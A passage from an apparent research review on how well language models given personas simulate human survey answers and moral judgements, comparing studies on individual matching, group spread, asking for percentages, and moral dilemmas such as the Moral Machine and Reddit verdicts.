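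Each persona had 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and 21 statements of personal values taken from their answers to the Human Values Scale. The sample prompt describes a 47-year-old woman from a small Polish town who says that equal treatment is very much like her and that following traditions is somewhat like her. These personas contain much more than demographics, but far less than digital twins built from long personal records. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so a finding that such samples fail to represent individuals runs against a commercial interest.

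For both people and models, Suchecki and Florès used a regression to predict answers from the 31 attributes and tested it on respondents left out of the fitting. The attributes explained 19.2% of the variation in people's answers, 69.5% in Gemini's and 73.1% in GPT-5-mini's. A model's share could be high simply because its answers vary less, so they multiplied each model's share by the ratio of the variance in its answers to the variance in people's answers. This gives the variation that the persona produces, in units of human variance.

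| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| – from country | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| – from other circumstances | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
| – from personal values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |
| Variation not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Correlation with the conditional mean | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

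The persona produces 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. The 0.192 here is an explained share, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.210 in Wang's study, which is a correlation. Squaring Wang's figure gives an explained share of 0.044. The attributes predict more here because they include personal values and the sample pools people from all 28 countries.

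The excess is greatest when a value stated in the persona resembles the question. An example is the question of whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. The persona explains 0.23 of the variation in people's answers, but the variation it produces in both models' answers is 1.22 times the total variation among people. In GPT-5-mini, 67% of the predictable variation comes from whether the person values following rules. Among people, that value accounts for only 10% of a much smaller predictable part. GPT-5-mini answers almost as if the stated value were the answer, but people who value rules often disagree about obedience.

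For demographic personas, the breakdown in the table matters more than the total. Country and circumstances together produce 0.308 in Gemini's answers, compared with 0.119 in people's, so Gemini exaggerates their effect. GPT-5-mini's figure is 0.118, almost exactly the human one, and its excess over the human total comes entirely from personal values. GPT-5-mini might not stay this close to the human figure with a purely demographic persona, because it might then rely more on the attributes it still had.

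Random error in people's answers explains little of this gap. If the survey questions had a reliability of 0.7, the persona would explain 27% of the variation in people's stable views. It explains 88% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, after correcting for the model's run-to-run variation. To close the gap on a typical question, the reliability of people's answers would have to fall to about 0.22, meaning more than three quarters of the variation in them would be noise.

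### Closer to the typical answer than to the person

Suchecki and Florès used their regression on people's answers to estimate the mean answer for each profile. Simulated answers correlated with this estimate at 0.59 and 0.55, and people's own answers at 0.44. Simulated answers therefore track the typical answer for a profile more closely than the answers of real people with that profile do. This isn't surprising, since most of the variation in people's answers is unrelated to the attributes in the profile.

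The correlation between simulated answers and those of the matched person was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. This is close to what we would expect if simulated answers were related to a person's answers only through the conditional mean, which for Gemini gives 0.59 · 0.44 = 0.26. The small difference probably reflects things the regression misses.

Random draws from the true distribution for each profile would correlate with individuals' responses at about 0.19, while the estimated conditional mean correlates at 0.44. The models do better than random draws but considerably worse than a regression on the same attributes.

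The models' average answer also differed from people's, by almost half a standard deviation on a typical question. In both models, simulated respondents were less in favour of teaching children obedience and more supportive of redistribution than the real people were. The models' answers were clearly nearer to the conditional mean than people's only after Suchecki and Florès removed these average shifts. A developer with no human data on a question couldn't make that correction.

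### Asking again and withholding information

One way to address overly predictable answers is to ask the model the same question several times and treat each reply as a different person with the same profile. Suchecki and Florès tried this with GPT-5-mini, asking every question three times in separate conversations for 1,000 of the personas. Two replies for the same persona were identical 70.5% of the time. With human variance scaled to 1, the variance between repeated replies was 0.098, only 12% of the 0.808 that the persona leaves unexplained among people.

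More randomness wouldn't solve the problem, because the random variation in the model's answers is unrelated to how the real person differs from others with the same profile. Averaging many runs would remove that variation and give a steadier estimate of the model's answer for the profile, but it would add no information about the person.

The researchers also tested what GPT-5-mini does when important information is missing. For each question, they identified the three attributes that best predicted its answers and withheld them from 1,000 personas. For life satisfaction, these were self-rated health, main activity and the person's feelings about household income. They did this in two ways, deleting the lines or marking the values "not recorded", to check that any effect wasn't just due to a shorter prompt.

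Both versions removed about half of the variation that the persona produced. Deletion changed 53% of the answers, compared with 29.5% that differ between two identical runs. The drop in variation confirms that the model uses these attributes and that the regression result wasn't a coincidence.

The other 28 attributes also took on more weight, accounting for 0.184 of variation with the full persona and 0.230 after deletion. In an earlier test that removed only the leading attribute, the second most important one became the most important on 13 of the 15 questions. On whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, answers varied more after deletion than before, and they then depended most on whether the person likes trying new things.

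When information was missing, the model's answers were on average less varied and no more hesitant, with the share in the most common category rising from 45% to 55%. This matters for demographic personas, which leave out nearly everything that determines a moral view. The developer can't tell from the answer that the model relied on whichever detail happened to be in the profile. A free-text reply might express some doubt, but these prompts asked for a single option.

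### Whether a persona helps at all

A simulated respondent can match a real one simply because both give a common answer. To find out what the persona contributes, researchers need to compare the same model's answers with and without it. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, using US data from the World Values Survey that covered 31 questions and more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Each persona included the respondent's gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity.

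| Share of answers that match the person's own | No persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would match 27.3% of answers. Both models clearly beat that without any information about the respondent, and adding eight demographic facts made no significant difference overall for either model. A researcher who tested only the persona version might have attributed the roughly ten points above chance to the persona.

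The overall figure combines increases for some groups with decreases for others. For Llama, personas raised the match rate from 34.7% to 36.6% among 506 low-income respondents, but lowered it from 36.3% to 34.0% among about 95 respondents classed as "other Christian". The changes tended to be largest in the smallest groups, where chance has the most influence. Both models matched white respondents more often than Black respondents, with or without a persona.

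The questions covered trust, immigration, religion and politics, but not abortion, homosexuality or euthanasia. A persona might help more on those three issues, because religion predicts views on them better than it predicts confidence in the World Bank, one of the topics covered. Both models are also small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023.

### Economic preferences in 74 countries

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the economic preferences of real people with those of matched simulated respondents. Some of these preferences are close to moral ones. The study covers 67,201 people in 74 countries, according to Suchecki and Florès. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, describes the method. Eight models answered the Global Preference Survey in the local language, each time using a persona with a real respondent's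 demographics and location. The survey measures altruism, trust, patience, and willingness to take risks, return favours and punish unfair treatment.

The models' agreement with individuals was systematic but modest. They recovered many of the differences by gender, age and cognitive ability. They did worse on differences between countries, capturing only about half of the cultural dimensions. They performed better for richer countries with more digital infrastructure.

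This is the opposite of Wang's study, where the models did better with country averages than with individuals. The subject matter may explain the difference. Wang suggests that models recover what people publicly say about a country, such as whether its citizens trust the police. People often write that young men take risks, but few write about whether Hungarians are more patient than Austrians. If so, a model's success at ranking countries on a well-known moral divide, such as gay rights, is weak evidence that it can do the same on less discussed moral questions.

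The results also differed by preference. Across models and countries, the within-country correlation between simulated and real answers was positive in about 92% of cases for altruism but only 51% for trust, about what chance would produce. These percentages reflect only the direction of each correlation, so even the correlations for altruism could be very weak.

### Would better models do better?

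One objection to these studies is that they used weak models. Wang tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and says the results may not generalise to larger or proprietary models. Taday Morocho and colleagues chose models of similar size. Suchecki and Florès used more capable models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, but both date from 2025 and neither was among the strongest available when they ran their study in October 2026.

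The higher correlations in Suchecki and Florès seem to support the objection, since 0.28 is ten times Wang's 0.028, but most of the apparent improvement could come from differences in design. Suchecki and Florès's personas included values, their prompts spelled out the answers, and their correlations pool people from different countries. Country accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's answers in their data, so a table of true country averages would correlate with individuals' answers at roughly √0.06, or 0.24.

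Comparisons that use the same design for every model don't show steady improvement from older models to newer ones. In the 74-country study, the correlation for trust was positive in 85% of countries with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the OpenAI models tested, but in only 22% with GPT-4o and 24% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. For altruism, the correlation was positive in 89% to 96% of countries, depending on the model. More reasoning may not help much either. Suchecki and Florès cite a September 2026 Pew Research Center report that found models matched people's answers about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

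*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025) tested four then-leading models on profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The profiles included attitudes and psychological traits as well as demographics. Wang reports that ordinary regressions still predicted life satisfaction better than any of the four models. This doesn't prove that the models reasoned badly, because the regressions learned from the survey's answers about well-being and the models didn't. But a researcher who already has some human answers should try a regression first.

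These results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform, and models have room to improve. A model that weighted the attributes correctly could raise the correlation with individuals from 0.28 to about 0.44 in Suchecki and Florès's data, and from near zero to about 0.21 within countries in Wang's. These limits are approximate because both come from simple regressions, but the gap between people and models hardly changed when Suchecki and Florès tried a more flexible method that lets attributes interact. A model that reached these limits would still leave about 80% of the variation in people's answers unexplained in Suchecki and Florès's data, and about 96% of the variation within countries in Wang's.

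## Whether simulated groups have the spread and structure of real ones

A simulation that gets individuals wrong could still get groups right. A developer testing a health assistant may not need to know which Catholic users oppose assisted dying, as long as the right share of simulated Catholics oppose it and their answers differ from those of other simulated users as real Catholics' answers differ from other people's. Studies that test this mostly find that models come close to a population's average answer but show too little disagreement within groups and are often wrong about which groups differ. Asking a model for percentages, instead of having it play one person at a time, fixes some of these problems.

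### Early results

The best-known early study, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers wrote a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of real respondents to US surveys that gave attributes such as race, gender, age, ideology and party. GPT-3 then continued each backstory with an answer. The researchers called the result a silicon sample.

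Such a sample could represent a country even though the people who write on the internet don't. The share of a population that votes a certain way is

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) · P(backstory)

where the sum runs over all backstories. The survey supplies the right mix of backstories, so the model only has to supply how people with each backstory vote. Everything then depends on whether the model gets that conditional distribution right.

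Early evidence from US politics suggested that simulated groups resemble real ones. GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. The 2,873 evaluators who judged the lists thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. Argyle and colleagues also found similar relationships between demographics, attitudes and behaviour in the simulated and human samples. They noted that these results don't imply that the model can simulate a specific individual.

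ChatGPT did worse in a test by Bisbee and colleagues (2024). They gave it the profiles of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies, including party and ideology, and had it rate each respondent's feelings towards groups such as Muslims, immigrants and conservatives from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but they varied much less. In regressions relating the ratings to respondents' characteristics, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of these had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave a different distribution of answers in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

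Too little spread in simulated answers can lead researchers to plan studies with too few participants. A researcher who used ChatGPT's answers to plan a study of growing hostility between the parties would have concluded that 33 participants were enough, when the human data showed that nearly ten times as many were needed.

### Whether subgroups add up to their parent group

In a real survey, a group's figure is always the average of the figures for the subgroups that make it up, weighted by their size, because both count the same people. If 60% of the women in a survey are religious, and 40% of the religious women and 80% of the others support a right to abortion, then 56% of all the women support it.

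A language model answers each prompt separately, so its answer for "a woman" need not equal the weighted average of its answers for more specific women. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, tested whether the two match, using two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. The abortion question offers four positions, from never permitting it to always leaving it to the woman, plus "other". The immigration question offers four policies towards unauthorized immigrants, from making them all felons and deporting them to giving them a path to citizenship without penalties.

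The researchers built personas at five levels of detail, starting with no attributes and adding sex, race, education and religion one at a time. At the most detailed level, 395 combinations of attributes occurred in the survey. For each persona, they recorded the probability that GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave to each answer. They then combined the answers for the detailed personas, weighted by each persona's share of the US population, and compared the result with the model's answers for simpler personas.

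The models matched real opinion on abortion poorly. With up to three attributes, the leading answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the researchers added religion and combined the results, the leading answer changed to permitting abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About half of the real respondents chose the first position and 23% chose the second. For women, GPT-4's expected rate of agreement with real answers fell from about 0.5 with sex alone to about 0.35 when the researchers built the same group from detailed personas. Mentioning religion apparently changed the model's answers much more than religion affects real people's views.

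The immigration answers were more consistent, but only because the models gave almost everyone the same answer. In nearly all of the 395 groups, GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models put more than 95% of the probability on one option. In the real survey, only about 30% of the groups were that close to unanimous, and even this figure probably overstates how much people agree. The groups averaged about 16 respondents, and a group with only one is unanimous by definition. A good simulation has to pass the adding-up test, but a model can also pass it by ignoring the persona, so passing is only weak evidence that a simulation is good.

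The study also shows with real data why agreement with people's answers is a poor measure of a simulated group. As in the earlier 60–40 example, always giving the most common answer matches more people than reproducing the group's split exactly. The table gives average agreement rates, weighted by group size.

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's most common answer | 0.56 | 0.59 |
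| GPT-4 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Random draws from each group's real answers | 0.44 | 0.45 |

GPT-4 agrees with people more often than a perfect copy of each group would. On immigration, it does so by removing nearly all disagreement within groups.

### What a high accuracy score hides

Comparing whole distributions of answers avoids this problem but has another. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) used World Values Survey data from five countries on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, then had language models answer for each group. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and both original and fine-tuned versions of several open-weight models. The study covered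 164 combinations of model version, question and method of obtaining answers.

The accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance a group's simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match its real ones. The models' median score was 0.83, but a baseline that ignored demographics and gave every group the survey's overall average distribution scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. This baseline matched or beat the models in 157 of the 164 combinations.

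For example, suppose 40%, 50% and 60% of three groups oppose some practice. Giving all three the overall figure of 50% is wrong by 10, 0 and 10 points, for an accuracy of 0.93. A model that exaggerates the differences and answers 20%, 50% and 80% scores 0.87, as does one that reverses them and answers 60%, 50% and 40%. Both scores look good, even though the first model makes society look polarised and the second puts the groups in the wrong order. Because demographics explain so little of most attitudes, real groups tend to lie close to the overall average, and any model whose answers are near that average scores well.

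The baseline had an advantage because it used the survey's own average, which the models didn't have. A model that scored 0.83 without seeing any answers has learned something about the population, but the score is not evidence that it has learned anything about the groups.

Da Silva and colleagues calculated how far apart every pair of groups was in the survey and in the simulation, then correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation would be close to 1 if the same pairs were similar or different in both, but the median was 0.06. Noise may explain some of the shortfall, because dividing a survey into hundreds of groups makes the human distances imprecise. A misread answer scale can't explain it, because reversing the scale for every group leaves the distances between them unchanged.

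Most of the original models made the groups too similar, but making them more different didn't help. The simulated groups differed more than the real ones in 9 of 52 cases, and the correlation exceeded 0.1 in only one of these. Training the models on survey data from Mexico moved their answers closer to the Mexican average but hardly changed how well they reproduced differences between groups of Mexicans.

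None of the four questions is a moral dilemma, and all the prompts were in English. Still, a researcher who reports that simulated groups are "83% accurate" should at least say how accurate the overall average would have been.

### Flat groups and outsiders' portraits

Multiple-choice answers can't show whether a persona talks like a member of the group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) therefore used free-text answers for the comparison, mentioned earlier, with group members and with outsiders imitating them. The study used six measures of similarity and four models from 2023, including GPT-4.

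The results varied by group and question. When the question was what life is like for members of the group, the answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people, and 23 for White people. On political questions, the figures out of 48 were 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people, but only 15 for White people. This pattern did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

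Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the training text refers to groups. People seldom state their own identity when they write, so text that names a group often comes from someone outside it. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 generated an answer that based the person's views on sounds and descriptions instead of images of the border. Sighted people may imagine that blindness affects political views this way. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of Black participants, probably because people's names appear alongside their own writing. The study didn't cover religion, but the same problem could affect simulations of religious minorities that outsiders write about a great deal.

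The models also gave less varied answers than people did for nearly every group and measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, didn't close the gap. By a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 was producing nonsense, and its answers were still less diverse than people's on every measure except the variety of words.

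### Knowing the distribution without acting it out

A defender of simulation could reply that models can describe how opinions vary and fail only when their answers have to reproduce that variation, and there is good evidence for this. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and repeated the request 200 times. It answered A every time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of cases.

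A language model often gives the same opinion every time it simulates the same persona. One study used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and 100 personas that stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. When the researchers put the same question to the same persona 50 times, the model gave an identical answer every time for 57% of the persona-question pairs tested. Real people with the same profile can hold different views, so a simulated population in which they all answer alike must be too uniform, too divided between groups, or both.

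Jang and colleagues then asked the model, without any persona, what percentage of Americans would choose each option. The usual measure of error here is total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The error was 0.46 with personas and 0.22 with a single request for percentages. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question didn't help. Even on the 25 questions where the model's percentages were least accurate, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for personas.

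Most general-purpose models show the same gap in *BehaviorBench* (2026), which covers behavioural science tasks. Models trained specifically on human behaviour are an exception. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when the researchers sampled its answers but last when they asked it to describe the distribution of answers.

### Where the spread goes

Li and colleagues suggest that models give uniform answers because training rewards accuracy, and always stating the majority belief matches the most people.

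This explanation doesn't fit the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. That stage rewards the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a share p of writers express a belief and the model gives it probability q, the expected reward is

p · log q + (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

In pretraining, a language model scores best on average when the probability it gives each view matches that view's share of the training text. A model that is certain of the majority view is penalized heavily each time someone expresses the minority one. The argument that training pushes models toward the majority view fits later stages of training better, where developers tune the model to be a helpful assistant and reward it for a single best answer.

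The evidence also suggests that the tuning stages are responsible. Jang and colleagues had versions of the open model OLMo-2 draw answers from stated distributions. The error was 0.24 for the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and rose with each stage of tuning, reaching 0.44. In another model family, further training on text other than instructions didn't raise the error. GPT-3, which was used for the early silicon samples, was also a base model, which may help explain why it did better than ChatGPT.

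*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. Each model answered for Americans in general and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. The models either answered as one person at a time, in free text that another model sorted into the survey's options, or directly gave the percentage of people who would choose each option.

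| | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Error when playing people | 0.25–0.27 | 0.37–0.46 |
| Error when giving percentages | 0.22–0.28 | 0.19–0.29 |
| Differences between groups, relative to real ones | about 0.7 | about 2 |
| Rank correlation with real differences between groups | 0.61–0.75 | 0.35–0.59 |

The last two rows cover simulating people. Tuned models make the differences between groups about twice as large as they really are, while their answers within any one group tend to be too alike. Base models understate the differences between groups but are better at identifying which groups are far apart. Neither simulates people well compared with the baseline of giving all four options equal shares, which has an error of 0.27. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger tuned model, had an error of 0.14 when giving percentages. Its base version isn't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can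 compare the two.

The correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 are much higher than the 0.06 in *Population Fidelity*, probably because of the choice of groups. Four of the six groups here were Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal and the very conservative. People often write about these groups' economic views, while much less is written about how married, employed Germans in their forties differ from unmarried ones.

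*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that conventional prediction models trained on survey data also produce too little variation, so tuning isn't the only reason for narrow answers. This follows from the earlier result that the conditional mean varies only √R² times as much as people's answers do. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) shows the same trade-off between accuracy and variation. Its most accurate model, fine-tuned on the World Values Survey, matched 57.9% of answers with a spread ratio of 0.50. A base version of Llama 3.1 matched 50.3% with a spread ratio of 1.22, so its answers varied more than people's.

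### How far asking for percentages goes

One remedy is to ask a model once for the percentage of people who would choose each answer, then draw the simulated answers from those percentages. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) tested this with three model families on the Turkish part of the World Values Survey. The error was 7 to 10 points lower than with personas. The spread ratio went from too low with personas (0.40 to 0.56) to too high with percentages (1.26 to 1.37) in all three families. Models asked for percentages may rarely give any option a share near zero. A correction that kept the average fixed brought the ratio down to 1.11 and reduced the error a little further.

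Some applications, such as simulating a user in a conversation, need an answer from each simulated person. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra computation. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans also had the right direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%, so the added variation wasn't pure noise.

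So the reply is largely right about single questions, although the percentages can be wrong. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) found that a model's answer probabilities for a whole population were close to some of the real answer shares but off by up to 23.5 percentage points on others. Increasing the spread also doesn't guarantee the right shape. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered test with 22 questions, fine-tuning raised the average variance of simulated answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 for human answers. But the simulated and real distributions were statistically indistinguishable on only two questions before fine-tuning, and on one or none afterwards.

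*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of predicted percentages. It combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, economic games and moral dilemmas, and tests 45 models. A score of 100 means the predicted distribution is exactly right, and 0 means it is no better than giving every option the same share. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its error was about 40% smaller than that of equal shares. Ten models scored below zero. Scores rose with model size and correlated closely with general knowledge (r = 0.94 with a demanding knowledge test), so the much stronger models of late 2026 would probably do better. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to the scores.

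Tuned models, which gave percentages, beat base models by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. Their advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and disappeared at a level equivalent to a 76–24 split on a yes/no question. On more evenly divided questions, the probabilities that base models assigned to the options were more accurate. Many contested moral questions are this divided, so a developer interested in them can't assume that a tuned model's percentages are the best available.

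### Who holds a view, and which views go together

Percentages for a whole country don't show which groups hold which views. A researcher can ask for each group's percentages separately, but the models are worse at this. Hu and colleagues compared scores for the general population with scores for specific groups on the same questions. For the top five models, scores fell by 9.9 points when the group was defined by religiosity, 5.0 for political orientation and 4.8 for religious affiliation, but only 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. The study used questions on which groups differ a lot, so the typical loss is probably smaller. But scores fell most for religiosity and politics, which are also the attributes most informative about a person's moral views.

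A model's apparent knowledge of groups can also come from sensitivity to any change in the prompt or from recall of published results. When Özkan changed a relevant detail in the prompt, the model's average answer moved by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale. Changing an irrelevant detail moved it by 1.49 points, so the first shift is weak evidence that the model understands how the relevant detail affects opinion. In another test, the model gave vote shares for a past Turkish election that were closer to the official result than the survey respondents' own reports were. Özkan attributes this to recall of a well-known result. When the model instead predicted each respondent's vote from their values, it gave the largest party 88% of the vote, compared with the 42.6% the party actually won.

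A researcher could make the group percentages pass the adding-up test by rescaling them to add up to the national figure. But the bounds described earlier still apply, so the rescaled figures could be far from the true ones.

Drawing answers from percentages also loses the connections between views. In the earlier example, half of a group accepts euthanasia and half values chastity. If a simulation draws the two answers separately, about a quarter of its people will hold both views. If only 5% of the real group holds both, the simulation has five times as many of these people as it should, even though it gets both percentages right.

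Using a separate set of percentages for each profile recovers only a little of this. When a simulation draws two answers independently within each profile, they can be related only through the differences between profiles. Their correlation is then at most

|corr(A, B)| ≤ √(R²_A · R²_B)

where R²_A and R²_B are the shares of variation that the profiles explain. If both are 0.10, the correlation can't exceed 0.10. Two moral views that correlate at 0.5 among real people would look almost unrelated in the simulation, even if the model knew every profile's percentages perfectly.

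One way around this is to draw the answers in sequence, asking for the percentages on chastity among people who have already accepted euthanasia. In principle, this can reproduce any combination of views. It also allows a consistency check, because the order of the questions shouldn't matter. Suppose a model estimates that half of a group accepts euthanasia and that 20% of those people value chastity, so 10% of the group holds both views. If it also estimates that half of the group values chastity and that 40% of those people accept euthanasia, then 20% of the group holds both views, and no population could fit both sets of estimates. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* tested drawing answers in sequence and found mixed effects on how answers combined.

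A simulation can match a group's distribution of scores much better without reproducing the relationships within the group any better, and with little improvement in matching individuals. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated how well 1,392 respondents to a South Korean survey about Covid-19 misinformation could tell true claims from false ones. Adding five real respondents' answers to the prompt cut the error in the simulated distribution from 0.72 to 0.23. But the simulation got the direction right for only 7 of 12 relationships between people's characteristics and their scores, the same as without the examples. The correlation between simulated and real individuals rose only from 0.12 to 0.18.

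## Personas tested on moral dilemmas and judgements

The tests so far mostly used questions about politics, trust or the economy. Several studies have given personas moral dilemmas instead, but few can compare a simulated group with real people from that group. Without that comparison, a study can show that a persona changes a model's moral answers, but not whether the change is in the right direction or of the right size.

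### Matching the average on the Moral Machine

Larger models come closer to average human preferences on the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model versions, without personas, on up to 10,000 generated dilemmas each. Takemoto measured how much each of nine factors, such as the characters' age or species, shifted a model's choices, then calculated the distance between these nine values and the human ones. The distance was about 21% smaller for a model with ten times as many parameters.

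Very different populations could produce the same human averages. People chose the young about three times in four, which could mean that a quarter of them always favour the old or that everyone favours the old in a quarter of the dilemmas. A model can match the average in either case, so the match doesn't show how much people differ. The match is also imperfect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models tend to have exaggerated, almost deterministic preferences where people's are more graded.

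### Real dilemmas with split verdicts

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, looked at disagreement directly. They used 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A model rewrote the posts to make the source harder to recognise. Each dilemma had about 32 verdicts from commenters, and the researchers asked each model for the same number. They then compared the shares that called the behaviour acceptable:

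gap = |share of people − share of model answers|

The models did well where people largely agreed. The gap was larger where people were more divided, and reached about 0.34 for OpenAI's models on the most evenly split dilemmas. Even the best models often kept giving the same verdict on those dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

Uniform answers alone would produce much of this pattern. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% agree. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly across five bands of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so its average gap would be about 0.25. A model that split its verdicts 50–50 on every dilemma would also average about 0.25, with small gaps where people are divided and large ones where they agree. The best single models scored between 0.23 and 0.25, hardly better than either of these crude strategies.

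The researchers tried two kinds of demographic persona, and neither closed the gap. One stated an age and a gender, taken from the ages and genders that forum users had mentioned. The other gave scores for age, gender and political leaning, inferred from the other forums each commenter used.

| | Average gap at temperature 0 | Average gap at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without a persona | 0.34 | 0.25 |
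| Demographic personas (two versions) | 0.33–0.34 | 0.27–0.29 |
| Panel of several models | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The left-hand column is more revealing because, at temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, so almost any disagreement must come from differences between the personas. The gap was about the same with and without personas, which suggests that varying age, gender and politics added almost no useful disagreement.

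A model could fail this way even with accurate information about every group. Suppose 60% of younger people and 55% of older people accept some behaviour. If the model gives each persona its group's more common verdict, every persona will accept it.

Telling the model which values to weigh worked much better than telling it who it was. Russo and colleagues sorted the values from people's and models' explanations, such as honesty or privacy, into 60 categories. For each verdict, they drew a new set of values according to how often commenters raised them in dilemmas on that topic. This cut the average gap to 0.08, about as much as two groups of 32 people from the same crowd would differ by chance. Profiles built from six broad moral foundations brought no improvement, so the level of detail seems to matter.

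This method relied on explanations from the people whose verdicts it was reproducing, which a developer with a new question wouldn't have. It also reproduced only the overall split in verdicts. The study has no breakdown of verdicts by age or gender, so it can't show whether personas from a given group answered like real people from that group.

### Assigned attributes and the answers they produce

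*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variation in personas' moral answers follows their assigned attributes. The researchers built 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, religion, occupation, politics and personality, and used them with eight models. Each persona read 131 dilemmas about everyday relationships and rated on a five-point scale whether the person who wrote the post or the other people were in the wrong.

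Political ideology explained between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variation, depending on the model. Each persona had one of four ideologies, and assigning four labels at random to 1,144 answers would explain about 0.26% of the variation on average (3/1,143). The observed shares are therefore close to what we would expect if ideology had no effect on the models' answers. Gender, country and social class also explained little.

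The answers did vary in some models. Xiao and colleagues calculated how many of the five options each model effectively used:

E = 1 / Σ p²

where p is the share of personas choosing each option. E is 1 if all personas choose the same option and 5 if all five options are equally common. It averaged 1.2 for Qwen3-4B, which gave all 1,144 personas the same answer on 17 of the dilemmas. For CoSER-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned for role play, it averaged 4.3. That population looks diverse, but its disagreements have almost nothing to do with the personas' politics.

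Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, had used the same 131 dilemmas and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave four larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 500 personas that specified age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality. Ideology and personality affected the judgements most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the dilemma's author least, and authoritarian-right personas most. Age and country mattered less, and social class had no significant effect.

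Both results can be true. Xiao and colleagues calculated explained shares dilemma by dilemma, while Liu and colleagues compared averages over all the dilemmas. Averaging cancels random variation, but small effects in the same direction remain. Suppose ideology explains 0.25% of the variation on each dilemma, always in the same direction, and the rest is unrelated from one dilemma to the next. Its share of the variation in personas' average scores is then

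0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.9975/131) ≈ 0.25

An attribute that barely affects any single answer can therefore account for a quarter of the differences in how harshly personas judge overall. This may not be the whole explanation, since the two studies also used different models and personas of different lengths.

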